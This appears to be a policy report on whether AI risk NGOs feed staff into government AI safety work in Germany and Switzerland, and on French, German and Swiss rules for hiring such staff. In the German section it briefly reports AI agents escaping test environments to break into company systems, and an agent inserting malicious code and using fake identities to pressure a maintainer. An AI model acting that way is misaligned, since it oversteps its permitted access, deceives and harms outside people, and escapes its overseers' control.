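Kira could still be a feeder even if it had no influence on the decision. It had to work out what such an institute should do, how it differs from a regulator and what foreign institutes offer. That knowledge would be useful to someone who applied for a policy job there, which is some evidence that Kira passes the second test of a feeder, teaching something that a government needs. The evidence on contacts is weaker, because there is no record of a meeting with any of the four offices.

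### Two ministries and two agencies

Both lead ministries will presumably have a say in who heads the institute. Wildberger belongs to the CDU, the chancellor's party, and the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, belongs to its Bavarian sister party, the CSU. Their ministries need different people, however, because the interior ministry is responsible for the BSI and police matters, while the digital ministry also wants to help AI companies grow. In a parliamentary debate on controlling AI, Thomas Jarzombek, a junior minister at the digital ministry, asked for it to be made easier to found AI companies, and also for global safety standards.

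The split between security at the BSI and safety at the BNetzA affects hiring more directly. The BNetzA is responsible for unintended errors, and dpa-AFX gives the examples of a self-driving car that detects an obstacle too late and a medical AI that misses a tumour. These serious problems call for experts in product safety, and a course on severe AI risks would prepare someone only modestly for that work.

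Loss of control, one of the main concerns of AI risk NGOs, does not fit neatly on either side. When an AI agent leaves its test environment and breaks into a real company's systems, as agents from OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, this is both an unintended error and a cyberattack. Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), published by the city's business promotion agency, reports that the institute is increasingly looking at such risks. This work should create some demand for people who have studied these risks, although neither agency has said publicly that it will hire them.

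Jarzombek told parliament that the institute should be a team that can "also help and also defend", not a classic authority. This is the clearest public hint about the kind of staff he wants, and it sounds more like security engineers than policy analysts. Britain's experience supports the need for engineers. In July 2026 an agent that the British institute was testing tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers. Wählisch notes that the institute had given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. A German institute that runs similar tests will need people who can contain the agents.

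But the work Jarzombek wants is only part of the institute's job. The institute also has to brief ministers and negotiate standards with foreign partners, which is much closer to what Kira does. The government has not announced the decisions that will determine how many posts involve this kind of work.

### The contest over the site

Berlin is the institute's site only for the first phase. Several states (Länder) and cities wanted to host it, and they can try again when the government plans the second phase.

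Saarland has campaigned hardest to host the institute. Its capital, Saarbrücken, has a university, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), the CISPA cybersecurity centre, two Max Planck Institutes and branch offices of both the BSI and the BNetzA. The state's premier, Anke Rehlinger, offered financial help, which could include temporarily paying the institute's rent. The opposition CDU group in the state parliament also backed the bid. Bavaria campaigned for Munich, while individual members of the Bundestag argued for Dresden and Darmstadt.

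Berlin has an advantage because the institute's advice has to reach ministers quickly and may involve classified material. Pralle and colleagues think the institute should stay there in the second phase for the same reasons. They note that Germany moved the headquarters of its foreign intelligence service from Pullach, near Munich, to Berlin on similar grounds. They also expect recruiting to be easier in the capital. Germany's long practice of spreading federal bodies across the country counts against Berlin. Saarland presents its bid as part of its effort to become a technology region, which is a reasonable aim but has little to do with how well the institute would advise the government.

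The choice of city would affect who applies. In Saarbrücken, the institute could recruit security researchers from CISPA and AI researchers from DFKI, who might be able to join without moving. Berlin would suit Kira's staff better, because Kira and the ministries it writes to are there. The institute could also be split, with technical work in one city and policy advice in the other. Someone from Kira would then most naturally join the Berlin office, but it might have fewer posts than an institute based entirely in Berlin.

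### Distance from regulators

Industry wants the institute kept separate from regulators to protect confidential information. A developer that lets the institute test an unreleased model may reveal weaknesses in it, which the BNetzA could use to ask the European Commission to act against the developer under the AI Act. Developers who fear this may refuse to cooperate, and the institute cannot compel them. As a partial remedy while the two agencies still form the institute's core, Pralle and colleagues suggest sharing only general findings with them and withholding information about individual developers.

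Bitkom therefore wants a research body that focuses on the threats the most advanced models pose to national security and technological sovereignty. Kira sides with Bitkom here, and a body without regulatory powers suits both organisations, although their interests differ. Bitkom's members include companies that would prefer less supervision, while Kira has lobbied for duties on the makers of general-purpose AI.

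Others want something broader or stronger. According to Wählisch, researchers at DFKI want the institute to deal with privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in fields such as employment, healthcare and law enforcement. The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, wants to bring together research, industry, supervision and testing. Its members are already developing methods for testing AI and would gain from an institute that needed them. In parliament, the Greens want to turn the institute into a capable and independent testing body and to expand the BSI. The Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026) records that their motion went to committee after a first debate on 13 November.

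The government says the institute will not regulate. But Claudia Plattner, president of the BSI, which is one of the institute's hosts, called in October for regulation that goes beyond companies' voluntary promises and for a body to check that they comply, according to Presse Augsburg's *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit*. She did not say that the institute should be that body, but her remarks may make developers hesitate to give an institute inside her agency access to unreleased models.

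The outcome of these disputes will affect who the institute hires. With a narrow mandate, it would need specialists in cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the behaviour of advanced models. The broader mandate that the DFKI researchers want would also require lawyers, social scientists and experts in fields such as medicine. People from an organisation that works on severe risks could compete for a larger share of the posts under the narrow mandate, though the institute might also be smaller.

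Making the institute separate from the regulators would probably help outsiders get jobs there more than either mandate would. As long as it consists of parts of the BSI and the BNetzA, the government can staff it with people it already employs. A separate body would need its own director, researchers and policy staff, many of whom it would have to hire from elsewhere. The legal form, which is still undecided, therefore matters to Kira's staff as well as to AI companies.

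Concern about severe AI risks should not in itself hurt an applicant politically. In the September debate, Karl Lauterbach of the SPD, which governs with the CDU and CSU, called for slower development of new models, and an AfD member said that nobody could want a superintelligence that acts on its own. Kira has also argued its case on grounds of national security and sovereignty, which are government priorities. CeSIA, by contrast, has attacked the French president's push for speed. Kira's staff may therefore look like less risky hires than CeSIA's, but no German official has said so.

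## Switzerland: work with the federal administration without a national institute

Pour Demain has brought federal civil servants, members of parliament and researchers together to discuss AI, but there is no public sign that a federal office carried out its proposals. Small organisations have many chances to be heard in Swiss politics, but the government has given AI work to existing offices rather than to a new body that would need to hire staff.

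### A proposal to monitor AI

During parliament's 2022 summer session, Pour Demain and the science think tank Reatch held a workshop on how the state could keep track of AI. Participants included members of the National Council (the larger chamber of parliament), civil servants, researchers and business representatives. The resulting white paper, Reatch and Pour Demain's *Monitoring artificial intelligence*, recommends that the federal government systematically record what AI systems in Switzerland can do and how they affect people. At the time nobody knew, for example, how often AI systems in the power supply made mistakes.

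Reatch and Pour Demain wanted to start with two pilot projects. The first would cover a single application in a safety-critical field, such as image recognition in hospitals. Researchers would find out how often a sample of hospitals used it, drawing on publications, patents and, if necessary, a survey. The second pilot, called "meta-monitoring" in the white paper, would identify which other fields most needed monitoring and which methods worked best. Self-driving cars, surveillance systems and weapons were among the candidates.

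Neither pilot would have created many government jobs. The administration would have commissioned the work, so that it addressed policymakers' questions and officials learned about AI themselves, but universities or an existing team of officials would have carried it out. If the government did not want to start the second pilot, an NGO could have run it, which might have given Pour Demain's staff work without bringing them into government.

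The white paper also responds to the objection that a state that singles out one technology might miss other developments. It argues that specialised monitoring gives better results and that the government can still watch other technologies. Reatch and Pour Demain thought existing legal mandates were enough for the pilots. If they were right, the government could have begun without a new law, and a lack of money or interest would better explain why nothing visible followed than a missing legal basis.

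The closest later work is a report that the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) published in October 2026. OFCOM surveyed all federal offices and set out current and planned AI measures by sector, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026). It aimed to show where authorities work with AI and where there are risks, according to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026). The report overlaps with the second pilot, but it came four years later, as part of work the government began in 2025, and OFCOM surveyed federal offices rather than hospitals or power companies. Like Pour Demain, some members of the National Council wanted monitoring, and they submitted the first motions on it in the first half of 2022, around the time of the workshop.

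### The study of energy and healthcare

In 2023, for *Navigating the AI Landscape in Switzerland*, Pour Demain interviewed experts from 38 Swiss organisations in two critical sectors, energy and healthcare, about their use of AI. Pour Demain expects both sectors to adopt AI quickly, with benefits such as more personalised care, less work for health professionals and a more resilient power grid. The experts were unsure who would be liable for automated decisions, and they worried about how to keep AI systems fair, secure and under control. They also wanted evaluation schemes and certificates for AI like those their industries have for other technologies.

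Interviews like these show which problems people in the two sectors worry about, but they cannot measure how common AI is in Swiss hospitals, which the first pilot was meant to do.

A published summary of the study lists the experts' concerns but no recommendations. The concerns suggest a need for clearer liability rules and a way to certify AI systems, but no public evidence shows that the study led a federal office to pursue either.

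The two projects are some evidence that Pour Demain passes the second test of a feeder, which is that it teaches something a government needs. Someone who worked on both would have met officials and parliamentarians and would understand how hospitals and power companies use AI. But most of this knowledge concerns everyday systems, not the severe risks from advanced AI that define a national AI risk NGO. Pour Demain's Swiss alliances have a similarly broad focus. The digital rights group Digitale Gesellschaft (2023) published a list of demands that Pour Demain signed with AlgorithmWatch CH, CH++ and opendata.ch, including one for research into explainable, trustworthy and environmentally sustainable AI.

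### Who handles AI in Bern

The Federal Office of Justice, OFCOM and the Directorate of International Law share the work on AI rules with the data protection commissioner and the Institute of Intellectual Property, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI*.

Since 1 February 2026, the Federal Chancellery, the government's central staff office, has had a contact point that takes questions about the administration's own use of AI and passes them to specialists in the AI competence network. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Competence Network for Artificial Intelligence* lists the Federal Statistical Office, the personnel office, the National Cyber Security Centre, OFCOM and the foreign ministry among the members. If an office wants to use a chatbot to answer the public, for example, the contact point can find officials elsewhere who know the subject.

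This arrangement mainly connects people who already have federal jobs, as an earlier interdepartmental working group did. According to the OECD's *Interdepartmental Working Group on AI* (2025), that group wrote AI guidelines for the administration, and the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, decided in November 2020 to dissolve it. By 2022 the Federal Statistical Office was leading the competence network.

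In September 2025 the Federal Council announced that it would examine expanding a federal AI coordination office in 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Council announced priorities for 2026*. The Chancellery's contact point may be the result, or it may be the small office the government was thinking of expanding. The Chancellery does not link the contact point to the announcement or say how many people work there.

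A large expansion looks unlikely for now. Swiss IT Magazine reported that in September 2026 the administration dropped two planned AI measures because it had only two million francs for them. In March it had budgeted 57 million francs for outside suppliers of data and AI services. The two sums are hard to compare because the larger one also covers data services and may be spread over several years. Still, the administration seems more willing to buy AI expertise than to create posts for it.

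Unlike the French and German institutes, none of the offices the Chancellery lists has the task of testing advanced models. OFCOM and the Directorate of International Law are probably the best matches for someone from Pour Demain, because their work on voluntary standards and international rules resembles a policy NGO's.

### Light regulation, later than planned

On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council chose light regulation of AI. Switzerland would ratify the Council of Europe's AI Convention, a treaty that protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but would not copy the EU's AI Act. A bill would implement the treaty through Swiss rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision. The government would make further changes sector by sector where possible, and industry would add voluntary commitments.

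Business associations were delighted with the plan, while the civil society group AlgorithmWatch called it timid, according to Swissinfo's *Can Switzerland steer a safe course to AI innovation?* (2025). Gabriel Meier, a lawyer quoted there, argued that Switzerland should stay close to the AI Act because Swiss companies that operate in the EU must follow it anyway. That approach would also have suited Pour Demain, because its staff know the AI Act from their work in Brussels, and their knowledge would be more useful to a Swiss office that had to apply similar rules.

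The government had promised to open the consultation on the draft law by the end of 2026 but now plans to do so in spring 2027. In October 2026 it published only an interim report on the work, which included an OFCOM "toolbox" for associations and companies that want to adopt a voluntary AI code. Parliament still has to debate the bill after the consultation, so any posts for supervising the new rules are probably years away.

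The bill's subject is a bigger obstacle for Pour Demain's staff than the delay. Drafting rules on discrimination and data protection mainly requires lawyers and people who know the sectors concerned. Knowing how an AI system might escape human control, or help someone build a biological weapon, would be of little use.

### Access without posts

Swiss law-making gives small organisations several ways to be heard. Before an important bill goes to parliament, the government publishes a draft and anyone may comment on it. Opponents of a new law can force a national vote by collecting 50,000 signatures, so the government has good reason to deal with objections early. Most members of parliament have other jobs and little staff, and rely on outsiders for specialist advice. Pour Demain can comment on a bill or help a member write a motion without the government having to hire its staff.

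A new parliamentary group on AI has nearly 30 members from both chambers, according to PCtipp's *Neue parlamentarische Gruppe nimmt KI in den Fokus*. Its supporters, the software company Salesforce and the AI users' association swissAI, are to supply expertise, topics and practical examples, while the consultancy Farner runs the secretariat. The group is open to more supporters, though they have no vote. Pour Demain could therefore try to join, but it would have to compete for attention with a company as large as Salesforce.

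Ministers from the Federal Council also discuss digital policy several times a year with people from business, science and civil society on the Digital Switzerland advisory board, whose membership changes from meeting to meeting. One meeting dealt with self-regulation of AI in the media and energy industries, according to PCtipp's *Schweizer Massnahmen zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats*. Pour Demain's interviews with energy experts would have been useful there, but PCtipp does not name the outside participants.

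This access may even reduce the demand for staff, because an official who can get a free briefing from an NGO, a university or a company has a weaker case for a new specialist post.

### Severe risks in parliament

On 2 October 2026, National Council members from all six parliamentary groups called on the government to put global AI risks, Pour Demain's main subject, at the centre of the AI summit that Switzerland will host in 2027. They wanted more resources and an explicit goal, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*, and Gerhard Andrey of the Greens described extreme risks as particularly urgent. Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, saw growing political pressure on Albert Rösti, the responsible minister, who wants as little regulation as possible.

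Their motions would instruct the government to use the summit to seek internationally agreed minimum standards on the extreme risks of the most capable models. The government would also have to support an international network for shared safety standards and independent evaluation, and strengthen Swiss initiatives for technical infrastructure. The Federal Council is willing to accept the motions but gave no reasons, according to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*. The National Council has not yet voted on them.

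The Federal Council rejected a more ambitious motion from the Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 co-signatories, which called for the summit to start a process towards a binding international treaty on severe AI risks. The government shares some of the signatories' concerns, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). It seems willing to work for common standards but not to commit to seeking a treaty.

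The cross-party motions are the closest this debate has come to a proposal for a Swiss AI safety institute, but as cash.ch describes them, they do not ask for one. Independent evaluation needs people who can test models, and some of them could work in Switzerland. Swiss universities could do this testing without a national institute. Press reports on the motions do not mention Pour Demain, but members of parliament need not say who advised them, so Pour Demain may have helped to prepare the motions.

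### The Geneva summit as an employer

The Geneva AI summit, on 21 and 22 June 2027, is the most promising source of temporary government work on AI in Switzerland. The department for environment, transport, energy and communications leads the preparations, working closely with the foreign and economic affairs departments. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is in overall charge as the Federal Council's delegate, according to PCtipp's *Fabiola Gianotti wird KI-Delegierte des Bunderates für Geneva AI Summit 2027*. The government chose her for her experience leading an international scientific institution and her contacts, which few people at a small NGO could match.

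The press has named nobody else on her team and reported no vacancies. The departments may have assigned existing staff or advertised posts on job portals that the press did not cover.

The budget suggests a small team. Blick's *Riesen-Gipfel in Genf* reports that the core event should cost about 6 million francs and that the government decided against a meeting of heads of state and government to save money. Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund stellt Finanzierung für Genfer KI-Gipfel 2027 sicher* (2026) reports that the money comes from the existing budget and outside contributions. If a tenth of the 6 million francs went on policy staff at 180,000 francs each a year, it would pay for about three people for one year. The share and salary are only illustrative, and the departments may also pay people from their ordinary budgets.

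Outside organisations can work on the summit without joining the government. The association Digitalswitzerland announced that it would take an active part in the planning, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Schweiz veranstaltet nächsten KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf*. Pour Demain included summit work in the programme lead post it advertised for spring 2026, so the summit helped to create a job at the NGO rather than in the administration.

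A temporary post on the summit team could still lead to a permanent one. Someone who spent a year preparing talks on minimum standards would know officials in several departments and have federal experience. The cross-party motions make a permanent post a little more likely, because the departments would need people who understand extreme risks if they had to negotiate such standards. But most of the work will end in summer 2027 unless the government continues it after the summit.

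## How the three states hire policy and technical staff

NGO staff who have not passed a civil service examination can still take government jobs in all three countries. France reserves most permanent posts for career officials but lets ministries hire contract agents for skills they lack. Germany employs many federal staff on ordinary contracts and sets their pay group by the level of the work. Switzerland ended career-official status for nearly all federal staff in the early 2000s and now recruits for each post separately. The law excludes few NGO analysts outright, but it affects how long they can stay, what they earn and which posts they can hold.

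### France: examinations, corps and contracts

Under France's General Civil Service Code, career officials normally enter by competitive examination. The best-known examination is for the Institut national du service public (INSP), which replaced the elite school ENA in 2022 and trains senior administrators. Regional institutes train attachés, who do much of the everyday policy work in ministries. Anyone with a three-year degree can sit the external examination for the INSP or the regional institutes. Separate examinations for people with professional experience require more years of work than most junior NGO staff have.

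France's state engineers belong to technical corps, whose members move between ministries and agencies during their careers. The most prestigious is the Corps des Mines, which recruits mainly from the École polytechnique and takes a few graduates of other elite schools, including the ENS. Two senior managers on ANSSI's *Leadership team* belong to it: the head of strategy, who studied at an ENS, and the head of control and oversight.

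CeSIA has taught at two of these schools, so some of its students may be able to join a technical corps. But students who enter an ENS through its main competitive exam are usually paid as trainee civil servants and owe the state ten years of service, counting their years of study. If one of them took CeSIA's course and then joined a ministry, this obligation would explain the move at least as well as the course.

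Contract work is the most realistic route for other NGO staff. A ministry may fill a permanent post with a contract agent if no corps of officials does the work, if the post needs specialised or new technical skills, or if the ministry has looked for a suitable official and not found one. AI evaluation posts fit the skills condition well, but general policy posts less so, because many attachés could do the job.

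A fixed-term contract for such a post lasts at most three years. The ministry can renew it up to a total of six years, after which any further contract must be permanent. The ministry can also offer a permanent contract from the start, or hire someone for a single project for one to six years. Pay depends on the duties, the required qualifications and the recruit's experience, which leaves room for negotiation. The state's digital directorate publishes reference pay for digital jobs, but this helps engineers more than policy analysts.

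People hired from outside can reach senior posts at ANSSI. Jennyfer Chrétien, who runs the director general's office, headed a think tank on the digital transformation of society from 2017 to 2022 and joined the agency in March 2023. Chloé Chabanol, who now heads operations, was a private-sector cybersecurity consultant before she joined as a policy officer in 2018. ANSSI does not say what type of contract either has. Chrétien's move from a think tank to ANSSI, a member of INESIA, is close to the route from an AI risk NGO into government. But her think tank did not specialise in severe AI risks, and she had many more years of experience than a junior analyst at CeSIA.

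People can also enter through a ministerial cabinet, a minister's team of personal advisers, whom the minister can choose without an examination. These jobs can be short because advisers lose their posts when the minister leaves, but advisers make contacts across the administration.

The High Authority for Transparency in Public Life (HATVP) must also check cabinet advisers for conflicts of interest before their appointment if they have done paid private work in the previous three years. The same applies to some of the most senior administrative posts. For other sensitive posts, the hiring authority does the check and can refer doubtful cases upwards. Most junior contract agents need no check. A salary from a non-profit probably counts as paid private work. For a former CeSIA lobbyist, the most likely result would be a duty to stay out of decisions that concern CeSIA.

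Citizens of other EU countries can become French career officials, except in posts that involve exercising sovereignty or public authority. Ministries can also hire foreigners on contract, but not for posts closely tied to sovereignty. AI security work may well fall under these exceptions, especially at the SGDSN and ANSSI.

Anyone who handles classified information needs a *secret* or *très secret* clearance. The employer requests it for a particular post, so applicants cannot get one in advance. Foreign citizens can sometimes get a clearance, but only French citizens may see documents marked "Spécial France". INESIA's other members are more open. Inria's competitions for permanent researchers have no nationality condition, and LNE employs most of its staff under private law. However, some Inria laboratories are restricted zones that newcomers need official approval to enter.

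### Germany: degrees, pay groups and fixed-term posts

German federal jobs fall into four career tracks. Policy officers and researchers usually belong to the highest, the *höherer Dienst*, which requires a master's degree or equivalent. A bachelor's degree normally leads to the track below it. A master's degree therefore matters more than in France, where people with a three-year degree can sit the examination for the top administrative posts.

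To become a career official in the highest track, a graduate also needs either state training or suitable professional experience, generally at least two and a half years of it. The work must match the level and field of the career. Three years of policy analysis at Kira could therefore count if the hiring authority accepted it as equivalent.

Ordinary employees don't need this additional qualification. Their pay group under the collective agreement for the public sector (TVöD) depends on the duties of the post, so someone with a master's degree who takes a less demanding job earns less. Jobs that require a master's degree start at group E13, where pay begins at about 4,900 euros a month before tax. Recruits with relevant experience can start on a higher step, and ministries also pay an allowance.

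An authority can hire someone for up to two years without giving a reason for the time limit if the person has not worked for the same employer before. Longer fixed-term contracts require a reason, such as a temporary project or cover for an absent colleague. The DE-AISI's first phase might provide such a reason if the government expects some of that phase's tasks to end when the permanent institute opens.

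German ministers have less freedom to appoint outsiders than French ministers. They can replace state secretaries and heads of directorates at any time, and they bring in some personal aides and press staff. People with party or parliamentary contacts have an advantage in getting these posts. Leicht of Kira, who once worked for a member of the Bundestag, has a more suitable background for them than someone who has only tested AI models.

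Citizens of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland can become German career officials unless the duties require a German citizen. Employees under the TVöD face no general nationality rule. Both groups need a security check under the vetting law (Sicherheitsüberprüfungsgesetz) to access classified material. The check has three levels, and the upper two normally also cover the applicant's spouse or partner. A long stay abroad can make the check harder, because the authorities may be unable to verify what the applicant did there.

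The German government has not published nationality or clearance rules for the DE-AISI. Many of the institute's policy staff will probably need a clearance, since some of its advice may involve classified material. Researchers who test publicly available models might not need one.

### Switzerland: open competition for each post

The Federal Personnel Act requires the Swiss administration to advertise vacancies publicly, with some exceptions. Successful candidates sign a public-law contract. The administration has no general entrance examination, although the foreign ministry selects its career diplomats through a separate competition. An NGO analyst can therefore apply directly for a specialist post at OFCOM or the Federal Office of Justice, in competition with civil servants.

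Contracts are permanent unless they state otherwise. A fixed-term contract can last up to three years, which would easily cover a post on the team for the 2027 Geneva summit. If employment continues beyond three years, it becomes permanent. Probation can last up to six months.

The Swiss federal administration assigns each post to one of 38 pay classes according to the duties involved. The recruit's experience affects the starting salary within the class. Members of the Federal Council, who serve as Switzerland's ministers, have a few personal advisers but no equivalent of the large French cabinets.

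Switzerland requires citizenship only for posts involving sovereign tasks that call for it. Under the Information Security Act, which took effect in 2024, staff in sensitive posts undergo either a basic or an extended security check. The technical jobs most similar to those at an AI safety institute are in the federal cybersecurity office, part of the defence department, and many of them probably require a check. Someone who drafts AI transparency rules at the Federal Office of Justice would probably need less access to classified information.

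### How the Besserstellungsverbot works

The Besserstellungsverbot ("ban on better treatment") extends the limits of federal pay to organisations that live on federal grants. The annual Budget Act contains the rule, and it works in four steps:

1. The organisation receives a federal grant. If the grant supports the organisation as a whole, the ban applies. If it pays for a particular project, the ban applies only when public grants cover most of the organisation's total spending.
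2. The organisation compares its employees with federal employees who do similar work. It may not give its own staff better pay or conditions.
3. If it does pay more, it checks whether an exception applies. A checklist from DLR, the German Aerospace Center, which also manages research grants for ministries, includes exceptions for some research institutes and for bodies funded mainly by a state that has its own version of the ban.
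4. If no exception applies, the organisation must show compelling reasons for higher pay. The Finance Ministry normally decides.

If a grant-funded institute wanted to pay a model tester 9,000 euros a month and a comparable federal employee would earn 6,000, the institute would have to offer no more than 6,000 or persuade the Finance Ministry that it needs an exception. A candidate with an offer from an AI company may not wait for the ministry's decision.

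The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, argued in its *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes zur Flexibilisierung* that the ban endangered some research institutes' participation in federal research programmes because they paid their leaders above the public scale. An NGO that depends mainly on private donations does not face this problem. It can pay more than the federal government, so some of its staff might have to take a pay cut to join a ministry.

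Public pay rules bind the BSI and the BNetzA directly because they are federal authorities, so the ban is not yet the DE-AISI's main obstacle. The exemption Kira requests would matter only once the institute became a separate organisation with federal funding.

### The exemption for SPRIND

The German federal government founded SPRIND in Leipzig in December 2019 to find and help develop inventions that could transform a market or solve a major social problem. Section 5 of its statute, the *SPRIND-Freiheitsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2023), allows SPRIND to decide for itself to let its own and its subsidiaries' staff earn more than comparable federal employees when it has compelling reasons.

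Even with the exemption, SPRIND has to follow a staffing plan that generally allows higher pay only for certain groups with prominent specialist or organisational roles, according to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über die Arbeitsweise der Bundesagentur für Sprunginnovationen* (2023). Both SPRIND's supervisory board and the government, as its owner, must approve the plan, and the research ministry monitors the decisions. The exemption mainly saves time, because SPRIND no longer has to wait for the Finance Ministry in each case.

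The government gave two reasons for the change. Demand for experienced researchers and innovation managers exceeded supply, so SPRIND had to negotiate contracts quickly. The government had also planned SPRIND for only ten years at first, so the company could not offer the lifelong employment that helps make public-sector pay attractive. Pay steps for long service were of little use to SPRIND's staff because the company might soon close.

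The DE-AISI would also have to compete for staff, but it may not have a limited lifetime. If it were permanent, it could offer secure careers, and some applicants would accept a lower salary in return. It would still struggle to attract the few people who can design tests for the newest models, since they have well-paid alternatives.

### A company or a public-law body

Pralle and colleagues recommend a federally owned limited company (GmbH) for the DE-AISI because it could combine flexible pay with flexible budgets. A company is not bound by public-sector pay agreements as a federal authority is, and a law could give it an exemption like SPRIND's. They cite a report by Rise, which sells payroll services, that pay for AI safety and alignment specialists has grown by 45% since 2023. Rise's data may not represent the German market, but the general point about competition for specialists doesn't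 depend on the exact figure.

Their budget argument is that federal authorities usually plan their spending year by year, while AI develops so quickly that an institute's testing priorities can change within weeks. SPRIND can carry up to 30% of its project funding into later years. If the DE-AISI had an annual budget of 60 million euros and the same share applied to all of it, it could carry up to 18 million euros into later years. The government would still control the company, since as sole owner it could appoint the director, issue instructions and demand information.

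The main objection is that most of these advantages come from special legislation, not from the company form alone. SPRIND became a company in 2019 but needed the 2023 law to get its present freedoms. Parliament might give a public-law body similar exemptions, and Pralle and colleagues acknowledge that this is an open question. They also note that some research institutes outside universities already have the same budget flexibility.

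Britain's example partly supports the objection. Its AI Security Institute is part of a government department, yet it pays more than the rest of the civil service. German law is different, so Germany could not simply copy this arrangement. But federal authorities can already pay premiums to recruit and keep officials who are hard to find, and parliament could extend these powers.

A company is still the safer choice for quick hiring, because German officials could adapt an existing law. A public-law body might be better for staff who want to move between the institute and the ministries without giving up career-official status. Someone from Kira would probably find the company easier to join, since they have no such status to lose. But Kira's policy analysts might gain less than engineers from the pay exemption if the institute followed SPRIND and reserved higher salaries for a few specialists.

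### Government programmes for outsiders

France and Germany both run programmes that place outsiders in the administration for a few months. They recruit mostly for digital skills and project management rather than for knowledge of AI risks.

| Programme | Usual length | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneurs d'intérêt général (EIG), France | Ten months in the early rounds | 11 in 2017, 28 in 2018, 32 in 2019 |
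| Tech4Germany | Three months | 32 places in 2022 |
| Work4Germany | Six months | 10 in 2020, 20 in 2021, 30 in 2022, 20 in 2023/24, 14 in 2024/25, 15 in 2025 |

France's EIG ("public interest entrepreneurs") programme began with 11 people on fixed-term contracts, who started work in their host administrations on 2 January 2017, according to *Présentation du programme « Entrepreneur d’intérêt général »* (2017) by Etalab, then the state's open-data unit. The cohort sizes in Etalab's *Présentation du bilan du programme EIG* (2018) show that the programme grew quickly. DINUM, the digital directorate, later sought 41 people for the fourth round.

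The programme has since become more specialised. For the seventh round, DINUM wanted people with solid entrepreneurial experience who could run digital services at a high level. It employed them as contract agents and sent them to partner administrations. An engineer who had founded a company and then joined CeSIA might qualify, but a policy analyst probably would not.

One of EIG's aims was to bring digital skills into the state (Pénicaud, *EIG 3 promotion*, 2020), so it matters whether participants stayed. The first three cohorts could have given the state at most 71 new long-term staff, but their sizes do not show how many participants stayed. Etalab's *Rapport d’analyse des promotions 1 et 2* (2019) evaluated the tools that participants built, their part in the state's digital transformation and the running of the programme. Participants' later careers were not one of its main themes.

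Tech4Germany took people with skills in product management, design and engineering. It paused for a year in 2023 so that its organisers could develop it further, according to *Tech4Germany 2023* by DigitalService, the federal government's digital company. DigitalService's announcement for the next stage of the fellowships, *Work4Germany 2026* (2026), covers only Tech4Germany's sister programme.

Work4Germany recruits experts in new ways of working from companies and non-profits. DigitalService employs them and lends them to federal authorities. According to its *Details zu Finanzierung und Vertragsfragen*, DigitalService offers autumn 2026 fellows E13 pay and the ministry allowance for six months, with possible extensions of three or six months. Authorities pay between 90,000 and 105,000 euros per fellow, which also covers recruitment, training and support. Because DigitalService is the employer,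 the fellows do not need a particular degree.

DigitalService's *Werkstattbericht Work4Germany* (2025) describes several people who stayed but doesn't give the share of fellows who did. One former fellow became a career official in the Bundestag's administration. Another remained at the labour ministry on a contract until the end of 2025. The Chancellery created a post for new ways of working after the programme. The labour ministry also created two permanent posts but filled them internally. The three cases are less than 3% of the 109 fellows, but DigitalService chose them as examples, so the real share could be much higher.

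All seven fellows in the March 2026 round had taken part before, so it offered newcomers no way in. Even in an ordinary round, DigitalService values the authority that comes from long experience in large companies, which few young NGO analysts have. But the same legal arrangement could work for AI policy, allowing a ministry to borrow an NGO researcher for six months without first creating a permanent post. This would be much like the secondments that CeSIA and the Paris Peace Forum asked funders about.

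Switzerland has no well-known federal fellowship of this kind. The closest equivalent is probably the administration's paid internships for students and recent graduates, which can last up to a year. These suit someone at the start of a career better than an analyst with several years of experience.

### One analyst in three systems

A hypothetical applicant is a 27-year-old with a master's degree in public policy and three years' experience at an AI risk NGO. She is a citizen of the country where she applies and has never passed a civil service examination.

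| Country | Route | Could she take it now? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Career official | No | Must first pass an examination |
| France | Contract agent | Yes | The ministry must justify using a contract |
| France | Ministerial cabinet | Yes | A minister must choose her, and the HATVP must check her |
| Germany | Employee in E13 | Yes | The post must require a master's degree and accept her subject |
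| Germany | Career official | Possibly | The authority must accept her NGO work as equivalent experience |
| Germany | Work4Germany | Unlikely | The programme prefers people with long experience |
| Switzerland | Federal employee | Yes | She must win an open competition for the post |

In France, her best chance is a contract with an office such as the DGE. If it hired her for three years and renewed the contract once, it would then have to offer her a permanent contract or let her go, when she was 33. After about four years of public service, she could also sit an internal examination to become a career official. A minister who hired her straight from the NGO would have to involve the HATVP, because her whole career falls within the three-year period.

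In Germany, her master's degree qualifies her for an E13 post if the authority accepts her subject. She might start on a two-year contract at about 4,900 euros a month, or somewhat more if her NGO work counts as relevant experience. Her three years of experience also exceed the usual minimum for career officials. But an authority that wants security engineers could reject her because her degree is in public policy.

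In Switzerland, a candidate from an AI risk NGO would apply for a specific post and could receive a permanent contract straight away. The hiring rules are the simplest of the three countries, but few federal offices have vacancies in her field.

An Italian candidate could apply for many contract posts in Paris and Berlin and for most federal posts in Bern, but she would find it harder to get French posts tied to sovereignty or access to documents marked "Spécial France". A computer science degree would help her more than French or German citizenship in getting a model-testing job at Inria, but it would not get her a classified post at the SGDSN.

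## What job adverts show about language and experience

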